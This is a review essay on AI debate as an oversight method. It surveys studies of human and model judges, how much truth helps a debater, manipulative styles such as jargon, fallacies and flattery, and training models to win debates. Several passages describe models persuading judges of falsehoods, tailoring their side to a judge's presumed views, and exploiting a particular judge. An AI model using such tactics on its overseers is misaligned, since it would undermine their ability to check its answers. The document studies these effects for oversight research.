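In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, which people tend to feel more strongly about than exascale computing or mirror molecules. One example was the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite web pages, including misinformation when it argued for the false side. The judges could ask questions but could not read the pages.

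| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (could be chance) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy directly, and the overall gap in accuracy is too large to be plausibly due to chance. They emphasize that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap between the methods differed by group because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though that difference between the groups could itself be due to chance.

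The comparison is also flawed because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 people took part in consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Initial accuracy was similar, so the debate judges knew about as much at the start of each session, but they may have read the arguments more attentively.

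The study's results still agree with those of Carro and colleagues in an important way. Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both methods, but from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. Sceptics did not clearly show this pattern.

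Both studies also found that consultancy makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 under consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 under debate. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in session $i$, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates. It worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, so those judges would have scored better by always saying 50%. Even the debate judges were overconfident. They were right 70% of the time, and would have scored 0.21 by always saying 70%.

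### Models that already knew most of the answers

The models in Carro and colleagues' study started from a very different point than people did. With no instruction about what to believe, the five larger models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. The table also shows what happened to each judge's initially right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
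|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |

GPT-5.2's gain was the only statistically significant change among these models, so Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. On this evidence, the paper's title is too negative about the models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. Their averages rose less than people's because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

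A short calculation shows how much the starting point matters. If a judge starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and loses a share $l$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,l$$

With people's rates, $c = 0.35$ and $l = 0.11$, a group that starts at 41% gains 16 points, and one that starts at 85% loses about 4. The break-even point is roughly 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85% and lost 6 points, only slightly more than this calculation predicts for people.

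The calculation assumes that people's rates would stay the same if they knew more. This is doubtful, because well-informed people are probably harder to talk out of a right answer. The models' correction rates are also uncertain, since each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct. Some of those answers may have been right, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

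The three small open models did get worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. For Llama and Gemma, the main problem was the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed the models each debate twice, once with each side first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models favored whichever argument came first, so the false arguments need not have been especially persuasive.

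That fits Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports that debate beats consultancy only for judges above a certain level of ability. The larger models may have been too close to the debaters in knowledge to learn much from them. Carro and colleagues did not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 knew which statement was true.

They also concluded that debate does not outperform consultancy for model judges, but they tested only Claude Sonnet 4 under consultancy. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% there, and the difference between its final accuracy under consultancy and under debate could be due to chance. We don't know whether GPT-5.2, which gained from debate, would have gained from consultancy too.

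### Beliefs given by instruction

Carro and colleagues told model judges what to believe so that they would start out wrong as often as people did. They stated either the true or the false general belief in each judge's instructions and asked it to answer from that perspective. Before the verdict, they told the judge to rely only on that belief and the debate, ignore its general knowledge, and change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

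| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |

Averaged over both beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while the other three hardly changed.

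GPT-5.2's results suggest that an instruction of this kind is not much like a belief. Without the instruction, the model corrected 43% of its mistakes. After being told the false belief, it ended up right only 5.6% of the time. It seems more likely that the debates helped it see which statement fitted its instructions than that the same debates convinced it of so many falsehoods. In one debate, the false side argued that nobody can ban a kind of aircraft that doesn't exist. A judge who has to assume that supersonic aircraft don't exist might not have noticed this connection before the debate, and would choose the false statement with more confidence after it. If this explanation is right, the second column partly measures obedience. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have conflicted and that some of the results may reflect how models handled the conflict.

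They also tried to implant beliefs in the small models by shifting their internal activity towards patterns typical of an invented character, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. On its own, this method made Llama and Qwen choose the false statement in only 34% to 37% of the cases where it was meant to, and it damaged Gemma's knowledge of the true statements. Debate did not significantly improve the small models' accuracy under any of these methods.

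Rahman and colleagues had also used instructions to give models beliefs, with the opposite result. They gave GPT-4o each human participant's background and COVID-19 opinions and had it judge the same claims. After debates, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about this background and 77.3% when they didn't. Without any background, it was right 69.8% of the time, and the human participants were right 70.1% of the time.

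They suggest that judges with human-like personas could help supervise advanced AI, but the personas did not make GPT-4o judge much like the people it was imitating. Its verdicts matched theirs in 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% when it had no persona. Two judges who are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If human judges are right 70.1% of the time and models with personas are right 78.5% of the time, they would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated. A persona may make a model more accurate for some reason other than making it judge like the person described, but a panel of such models can't replace a panel of those people.

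### Panels of judges

All these judges decided alone. A panel might cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote among models does, or help its members reason together. Carro and colleagues tested both ideas with people and with models.

Each vote among people combined the answers of three participants who had separately read the same debate, and there were 72 such groups. In a weighted vote, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence. If one judge is 90% confident that Rome is farther north and two are each 40% confident that New York is, Rome wins by 90 to 80. After the debates, weighted voting was right in 65.3% of groups, the best result for people in the study, and simple majority voting was right in 62.5%, a difference of two groups.

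Pooling the votes probably made the verdicts slightly more accurate than the debates alone had. In the experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Filtering by confidence may still help. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75%, but little more than a quarter of the verdicts remained.

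Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. People in groups of two to four were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it for three to ten minutes, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people who discussed the debate with two models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Each model panel had three or seven judges. Some were told the true general belief and the rest the false one, and one group always outnumbered the other by one. Using seven judges instead of three did not significantly improve any method. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% for the majority's answer after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Nearly all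 of this drop came from panels in which most judges had been told the true belief. Part of the drop may be due to the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that reached no agreement as wrong.

In discussions that did not require a consensus, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. Carro and colleagues compared how often these judges abandoned a right answer with how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

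| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one. This would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend, but with three judges the difference could be due to chance. In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often, though the contrast between mixed and identical panels was clear only with seven judges. With seven, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while identical panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%.

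This gives some support to the theoretical argument that a jury's diversity matters more than its size. But the judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause. Judges told the false belief followed it less closely in mixed panels, which may have made them easier to persuade. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether different models need to talk to each other to benefit from their differences or whether voting is enough.

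## Is the truth easier to argue for, and can rhetoric defeat it?

Judged debate depends on the premise that a lie is harder to tell than to refute. If this is right, a persuader should succeed more often with a true claim than with a false one, a difference called the truth advantage. This advantage has to be large enough to outweigh the skill of a debater arguing the false side, because a judge may respond to how the debaters argue as well as to what they argue.

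### One persuader

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the truth advantage in conversations between one persuader and one listener. People first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, they had to say whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). People got about half of the questions right.

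They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three of the experiments, and either GPT-5 or another person in the fourth. Each adviser was told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

Jones and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people learn to distrust an adviser that is often wrong, so the advisers built up a track record over the five conversations. To separate the effects of truth and reputation, the researchers pooled people's first conversations with those final conversations in which the adviser was as likely to argue for the truth as for a falsehood. In the 677 pooled conversations where a model disagreed with the listener, it persuaded the listener 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

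This average hides a large difference between confident and unsure listeners. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often the model succeeded.

| Listener's confidence at the start | Model argues for the truth | Model argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 83% | 82% | About 1 point |
| 90 out of 100 | 77% | 60% | About 17 points |

The advantage came mainly from people who were confident and right, which made them harder to talk out of their answer. They probably knew something that let them spot a mistake. But confidence doesn't reliably show who has such knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong.

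This is discouraging for judged debate, where many judges, like those of Michael and colleagues, begin with close to 50% confidence in each answer. A single persuader would do almost as well with a lie as with the truth before such judges.

The truth advantage also seemed to depend on conversation. In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line hint that named an answer. Among people who never learned whether the adviser had been right, hints changed an answer 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. Conversations changed an answer 81% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a false answer. Naming the true answer was therefore not enough to make it more persuasive than a false one. But an adviser that argued for the truth in these conversations had always done so before, and in the first conversation the gap was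 only 65% to 59%, which could be chance.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The table gives their success in the final conversation.

| Adviser | Argues for the truth | Argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

The advantage was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between 15 and 32 points could be chance, and so could GPT-5's advantage itself. The figures also show what the conversations did to accuracy. The adviser always disagreed with the listener in the final conversation, and about half of the listeners had started with the right answer. Those who started out wrong became right whenever a true argument succeeded, and those who started out right stayed right whenever a false one failed. Accuracy after talking to GPT-5 was therefore about

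$$\tfrac{1}{2}(78\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100\% - 63\%) \approx 58\%$$

and about 66% after talking to a person. GPT-5 was the better persuader, but its listeners ended up with fewer right answers.

Some of the truth advantage may also come from models conceding. Across the four experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. The sourdough question accounted for almost half of the concessions. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had removed the questions that caused the most concessions. When conversations with concessions were excluded, the overall 10-point advantage shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant, but the link with confidence became stronger.

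None of these conversations was a debate, because only the listener could object. A listener who doesn't know how doubling works can't find the flaw in even a weak case for day 5. In a debate, an opponent could point out that a starter that is half-size on day 5 would be full-size on day 6. So debate might still help unsure listeners, even though the truth had no advantage with them in conversation. But even where the truth does have an advantage in conversation, the honest side could still lose a debate, because the judge also has to weigh a liar's replies.

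### Positions that a model holds

When a model argues for a false answer to a question it could answer correctly, it is also arguing against its own answer. Jones and colleagues point out that their experiments can't separate the effects of these two things. The apparent advantage for truth may be an advantage for whatever answer the model would have given anyway. If so, that advantage would go to a false answer whenever the model was mistaken.

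Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, to study the effect of a model's own position. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of the original 300.

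A model therefore counted as holding a position if it gave that position consistently. The researchers acknowledge that this is a minimal notion of belief. A model might repeat an answer because its training rewarded that kind of answer, and consistency doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Every pair of models then debated each question from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four models earned higher persuasiveness ratings when they argued for positions they held.

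The judge may be the reason. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever models were debating and whichever side each took. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge tended to agree with the debaters' own positions, they would win more often when defending those positions, even if they argued no better.

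Another comparison supports this explanation. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that a model had written on the same question, one for the position the model held and one against it. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they doubt that this carries over to AI. It seems simpler to suppose that the debate judge partly rewarded the conclusion.

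Human persuaders in the Jones experiments did about equally well on average whether they argued for their own first answer (50%) or against it (48%), but the results followed a pattern that these averages don't show.

| What the person had to argue for | It was their own first answer | It was not their own first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 56% | 74% |
| A falsehood | 43% | 26% |

People were worst at arguing for falsehoods they had rejected, which fits the idea that lying is hard. But they were best at arguing for truths they had got wrong at first, so belief alone doesn't make someone persuasive. The four figures in this table are uncertain because they come from only 123 conversations.

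A model that is allowed to pick its side doesn't reliably pick the position it holds. When Carro and colleagues told a model that its judge was likely to disagree with it, the model often defended the judge's presumed view instead of its own. Without a description of the judge, it rarely switched. This is a problem for open consultancy, which treats the side a model chooses as its answer, because that choice may depend on what the model is told about the judge.

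### Rhetoric in a detective story

Liu and colleagues tested rhetoric inside a debate using four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each debater gave three speeches, first presenting selected facts, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting the other side. Neither could invent evidence. The judges had not read the stories and knew only what the debaters told them.

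The researchers produced a plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in a manipulative style and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The restyled side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the effect of the style could not be mistaken for the effect of the truth. In the debate about Rome and New York, a speaker using jargon might call the snow "a robust cryospheric indicator of high latitude".

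This produced 64 styled debates and four plain ones. Each of 369 people read a single debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues fitted the model

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A}) = \alpha + \beta X$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the chance that a person sides with the first speaker, A. $X$ is $+1$ if A used the style, $-1$ if the opponent did and 0 if neither did. The reported shift is

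$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. So the shift is half the difference between how often A wins with the style and how often A wins against it.

| Style | What changed in the speeches | Shift towards the styled side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Information appeared in a different place, to fix an early impression | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
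| Fallacies | The speaker used errors such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | The speaker used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Wordiness | The speeches were longer and gave an extra reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The four styles together clearly affected verdicts. But each style had too few judges for a firm result on its own, and the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. The figure for wordiness is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches contained an extra argument, and a judge might reasonably find three reasons more convincing than two.

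The most important limit is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Its rebuttal was taken from the plain version of the debate, so it could not point out a false dilemma or ask what the jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent's presence alone doesn't protect judges from rhetoric, but it did not test how judges would do if the opponent attacked the rhetoric directly, as debate is supposed to make happen.

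Two other features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be for an ordinary styled speech. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if the style moved at least one of six model judges towards the styled side and moved none of them away. They also told the debaters which style to use. A model trained to win might discover wordiness or jargon for itself, but this experiment can't show how often. It also used only four stories, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

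After giving their verdicts, people said which side they thought had argued in a biased way. Only 30% correctly picked the styled side. Those who did had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a trick may help people resist it, but rejecting a side could also make people more likely to call it biased.

What people paid attention to may also matter. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, such as a suspect's motive. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists might direct judges to such evidence, as courts have used them to do, but they didn't test this.

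### What a shift of 8.6 points does to accuracy

Suppose a judge is right in 60% of plain debates, and a style moves verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side uses it. If $w$ is the share of debates in which the wrong side is the one with the style, the judge's accuracy in percent is

$$60 + 8.6\,(1 - 2w)$$

| Who uses the style | $w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right side | 0 | 68.6% |
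| Each side equally often | 0.5 | 60.0% |
| Only the wrong side | 1 | 51.4% |

If only liars use the style, the judge loses most of the accuracy that debate had added and does barely better than chance. Using the ends of the 95% interval instead of 8.6 would put accuracy between 45.8% and 57.1%.

If each side uses the style equally often, the gains and losses cancel and average accuracy stays at 60%, but the verdicts become less dependable. The judge is right 68.6% of the time when the side arguing for the truth uses the style and 51.4% when the other side does, so in at least 17 debates out of 100 the verdict depends on which side uses it. The effects might also cancel if both sides used the style in the same debate, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

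The shift would probably be smaller for a judge with better evidence. The same change in log-odds would lower a judge's accuracy from 90% to only about 86%. The people in this experiment were right only about half the time overall, which is the range where style can change accuracy the most.

### The order of speaking

Speaking first seemed to help more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 61% of the debates, 11 points more than an even split, compared with the 8.6 points for style.

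However, the right side always went first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. If the stories where it went first happened to be easier, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect. Liu and colleagues balanced the order across the whole experiment, which protects their estimate of the effect of style, but four stories are too few to measure the effect of order well.

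The small judges Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-4B had favoured the first side, but when Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this preference may be fair, because the second speaker had read the opponent's latest argument and had the last word.

Some judges favor the side presented first and others the side presented second, so no fixed order is neutral. Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge has to read one side first. A model can judge each order separately, but a person remembers the first reading, so experimenters have to show the two orders to different people.

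### Fallacies and confident falsehoods

Researchers were testing models' resistance to bad arguments before most experiments with judged debate took place. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 try to persuade GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 of 200 claims on contested topics, such as whether it should be legal to declaw a cat. The persuading GPT-3.5 argued normally in one version, while in another a helper model rewrote its messages to include fallacies such as personal attacks, appeals to popularity and false information.

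According to the paper's headline figures, fallacies succeeded 41% more often than logical reasoning at convincing GPT-3.5, and 69% more often at convincing GPT-4. These are relative increases, and they don't match the average success rates the paper also reports.

| Model being persuaded | Normal argument | Fallacious argument | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 37% | 28% |
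| GPT-4 | 37% | 67% | 81% |

By either measure, both models gave in more often to the fallacies, and the effect was larger for GPT-4. Having a helper doesn't by itself explain this. A different helper, which improved the arguments without using fallacies, convinced GPT-4 of hardly any claims on which the fallacious helper had failed. On another 28% of claims, the fallacious helper succeeded and the other failed.

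The claims had no right answers, so agreeing with one wasn't necessarily a mistake. As in the Jones experiments, no opponent pointed out the persuader's fallacies to the model. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had copies of a language model debate questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, another defended a false answer forcefully without admitting any doubt, and a third judged. Neither side could reply to the other. The study used five small open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

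To give more weight to confident mistakes, the researchers calculated

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge chose the falsehood and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with confidence 0.9, and right on the other seven, with confidence 0.6. It is wrong 30% of the time, but the weighted rate is 39%, because it was surest when it was wrong.

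All five models sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. For most of them, the weighted rate was lowest when each answer was limited to around 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out details that the judge needed, and longer ones may have given the forceful side more room. Both sides had the same limit here, unlike in the test of wordiness by Liu and colleagues.

The experiment can't show how much the forceful tone mattered, because Agarwal and Khanna always had the falsehood argued forcefully and the truth neutrally. A judge may have chosen the falsehood simply because it was already inclined toward the misconception. Testing all four combinations of truth and tone would separate the two explanations, much as Liu and colleagues did when they gave each side in turn the style they were testing.

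### Emotion and flattery

Emotional language has a smaller and less consistent effect on how convincing an argument is than one might expect. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) started with pairs of English or German arguments for the same conclusion, one more emotional than the other. GPT-4o added or removed emotion while keeping the content nearly the same, and people chose the more convincing argument in each version of the pair.

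Between 54% and 62% of the judgements, depending on the source of the arguments, didn't change. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 points. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, emotion hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Some judgements would probably have changed even without a difference in emotion, so the balance between helping and hurting is more informative than the total number of changes.

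Eleven models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, showed broadly the same pattern as people. However, they were poor at predicting which particular arguments people would find more convincing, and the weakest did no better than chance. A model judge may therefore be about as sensitive to emotion as a human judge, but be swayed by it in different cases.

Emotion can also make a bad argument harder to recognise without making it much more convincing. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), models added emotional language to short fallacious arguments, and people with higher education tried to name the fallacy. The added emotion lowered their score on the five types of fallacy from 0.56 to about 0.48, where 1 is perfect. They recognised about 86% of the emotional versions as fallacious, compared with about 91% of the originals, but rated the emotional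 versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

For three of the four models that wrote the arguments, people were worse at spotting fallacies when the model put emotive words into the original sentence than when it added an anecdote or image. One example described an "overweight" person's lifespan as "heartbreakingly shortened". The reasoning is still circular, but the emotive words give readers other things to react to. An added anecdote leaves the original wording unchanged, so the argument is easier to examine. All the arguments in the study were fallacious, so it doesn't show whether emotion also makes people less suspicious of sound arguments.

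In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. A model that flattered the listener in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, even after the researchers adjusted for how the listener had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Acknowledging the listener's view was associated with failure, perhaps because models did this more when they met resistance. GPT-5 flattered listeners in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% of comparable ones for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, so flattery can't be the main reason that models persuade people.

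### How easily should a judge be persuaded?

A judge that resists every bad argument may also resist good ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes this as a tension for human judges, who have to be open to argument but should not decide a case by the advocates' skill. Suttle and Lillis tested models on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Stronger and weaker models wrote the arguments for each side, and other models decided the case.

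If replacing a stronger advocate with a weaker one changes the verdict while the facts and law stay the same, the judge is responding to the advocate. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a better advocate may find a better legal argument. Suttle and Lillis therefore also examined legal content and rhetorical form separately, and compared the models' verdicts with human experts' assessments of the arguments.

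They also ran trials with only one advocate and found that adding a second changes how persuadable a model appears to be, which is another reason not to assume that results from one persuader apply to debates. They cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, which used small judges, may overstate how easily current judges are persuaded.

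But a judge that is harder to persuade isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that ignored both debaters would be unaffected by jargon, flattery and speaking order, but it would also learn nothing from the debate. To tell the difference, an experiment has to vary both the truth and the style of the arguments, and measure whether resisting rhetoric makes the judge reject true arguments. Suttle and Lillis could not measure this effect on accuracy, because they deliberately chose cases with no uncontroversial right answer.

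## Does training models to win make them truthful or only persuasive?

In most experiments so far, researchers told models that had not been trained to win debates to argue, and the models relied on habits they already had. Training can replace those habits. A model rewarded for persuading a judge will learn to write whatever persuades that judge, whether that is better evidence or more capital letters. Models learned to bluff from human writing, but this matters less if training them to win makes them truthful. If it makes them better at bluffing instead, good results from models without that training offer little reassurance. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so experiments that train models to win are also the most direct test of their idea.

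When experimenters assign the sides, training models to win may make the judge's verdicts more accurate, but it can't make the models themselves truthful, because each has to defend a falsehood half the time. When a model chooses its own answer, training can also change how often that answer is right.

### How the reward works

Suppose one model plays both sides of the debate about Rome and New York, which researchers call self-play. After reading the arguments, the judge gives Rome a probability $p_R$ and New York a probability $p_N$. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan used a reward that amounts to

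$$r_{\text{Rome}} = \ln\frac{p_R}{p_N}, \qquad r_{\text{New York}} = -\,r_{\text{Rome}}$$

If the judge is 75% sure of Rome, the reward is about 1.1 for the Rome argument and -1.1 for the New York argument. The two rewards always sum to zero, so a debater gains as much from weakening the opponent's case as from strengthening its own. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make arguments like the winning one more likely and arguments like the losing one less likely. This repeats with debates on other questions.

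This reward does not use the correct answer. If the judge had preferred New York, the program would have reinforced the argument about snow. Sam Bowman, who worked on the project, explained in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* why he did not expect the models to just make things up. Debaters have to support their factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a quotation or a piece of code. The judge should also stay at 50% if neither side has made a complete case, even if one side argued much better.

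### Early experiments

Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and a program checked the quotations. He also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps of training. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

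The figures average over the same debaters at each stage, so this gain came from training the judge. The debaters learned to win more often, but Anthropic's report found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was stronger, the verdict depended heavily on which side that debater defended.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, a link earlier work had not shown. They trained Llama 3 8B on the same kind of questions, with two rounds of speeches. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had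 trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

In debates against versions of itself from other stages, the model's win rate rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance, although the judge had no further training. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar trend when they selected persuasive arguments instead of training the debaters.

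Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant. The judge accepted its answers 36% of the time before training and 50% after, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, while 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' success with the original judge correlated almost perfectly with their success with another judge, GPT-4o (0.98). The correlation was much weaker for the consultants (0.51), so the consultant had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

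Refuting the opponent contributed little to these results. The table compares debate with three ways of using consultants, averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Only the last step lets the two sides answer each other, and it adds 2 points. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. So the debaters learned in training to quote more from a text they couldn't misquote. That is useful, but we can't tell from this what they would learn without such a text.

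### A solver and a critic

Later experiments let the model choose its answer and hid nothing from the judge. A solver writes a solution, a critic may attack it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Let $q$ be the share of the solver's answers that are right, $a$ the chance that the judge approves a right answer, and $b$ the chance that the judge approves a wrong one. The solver's average reward is

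$$R = qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b)$$

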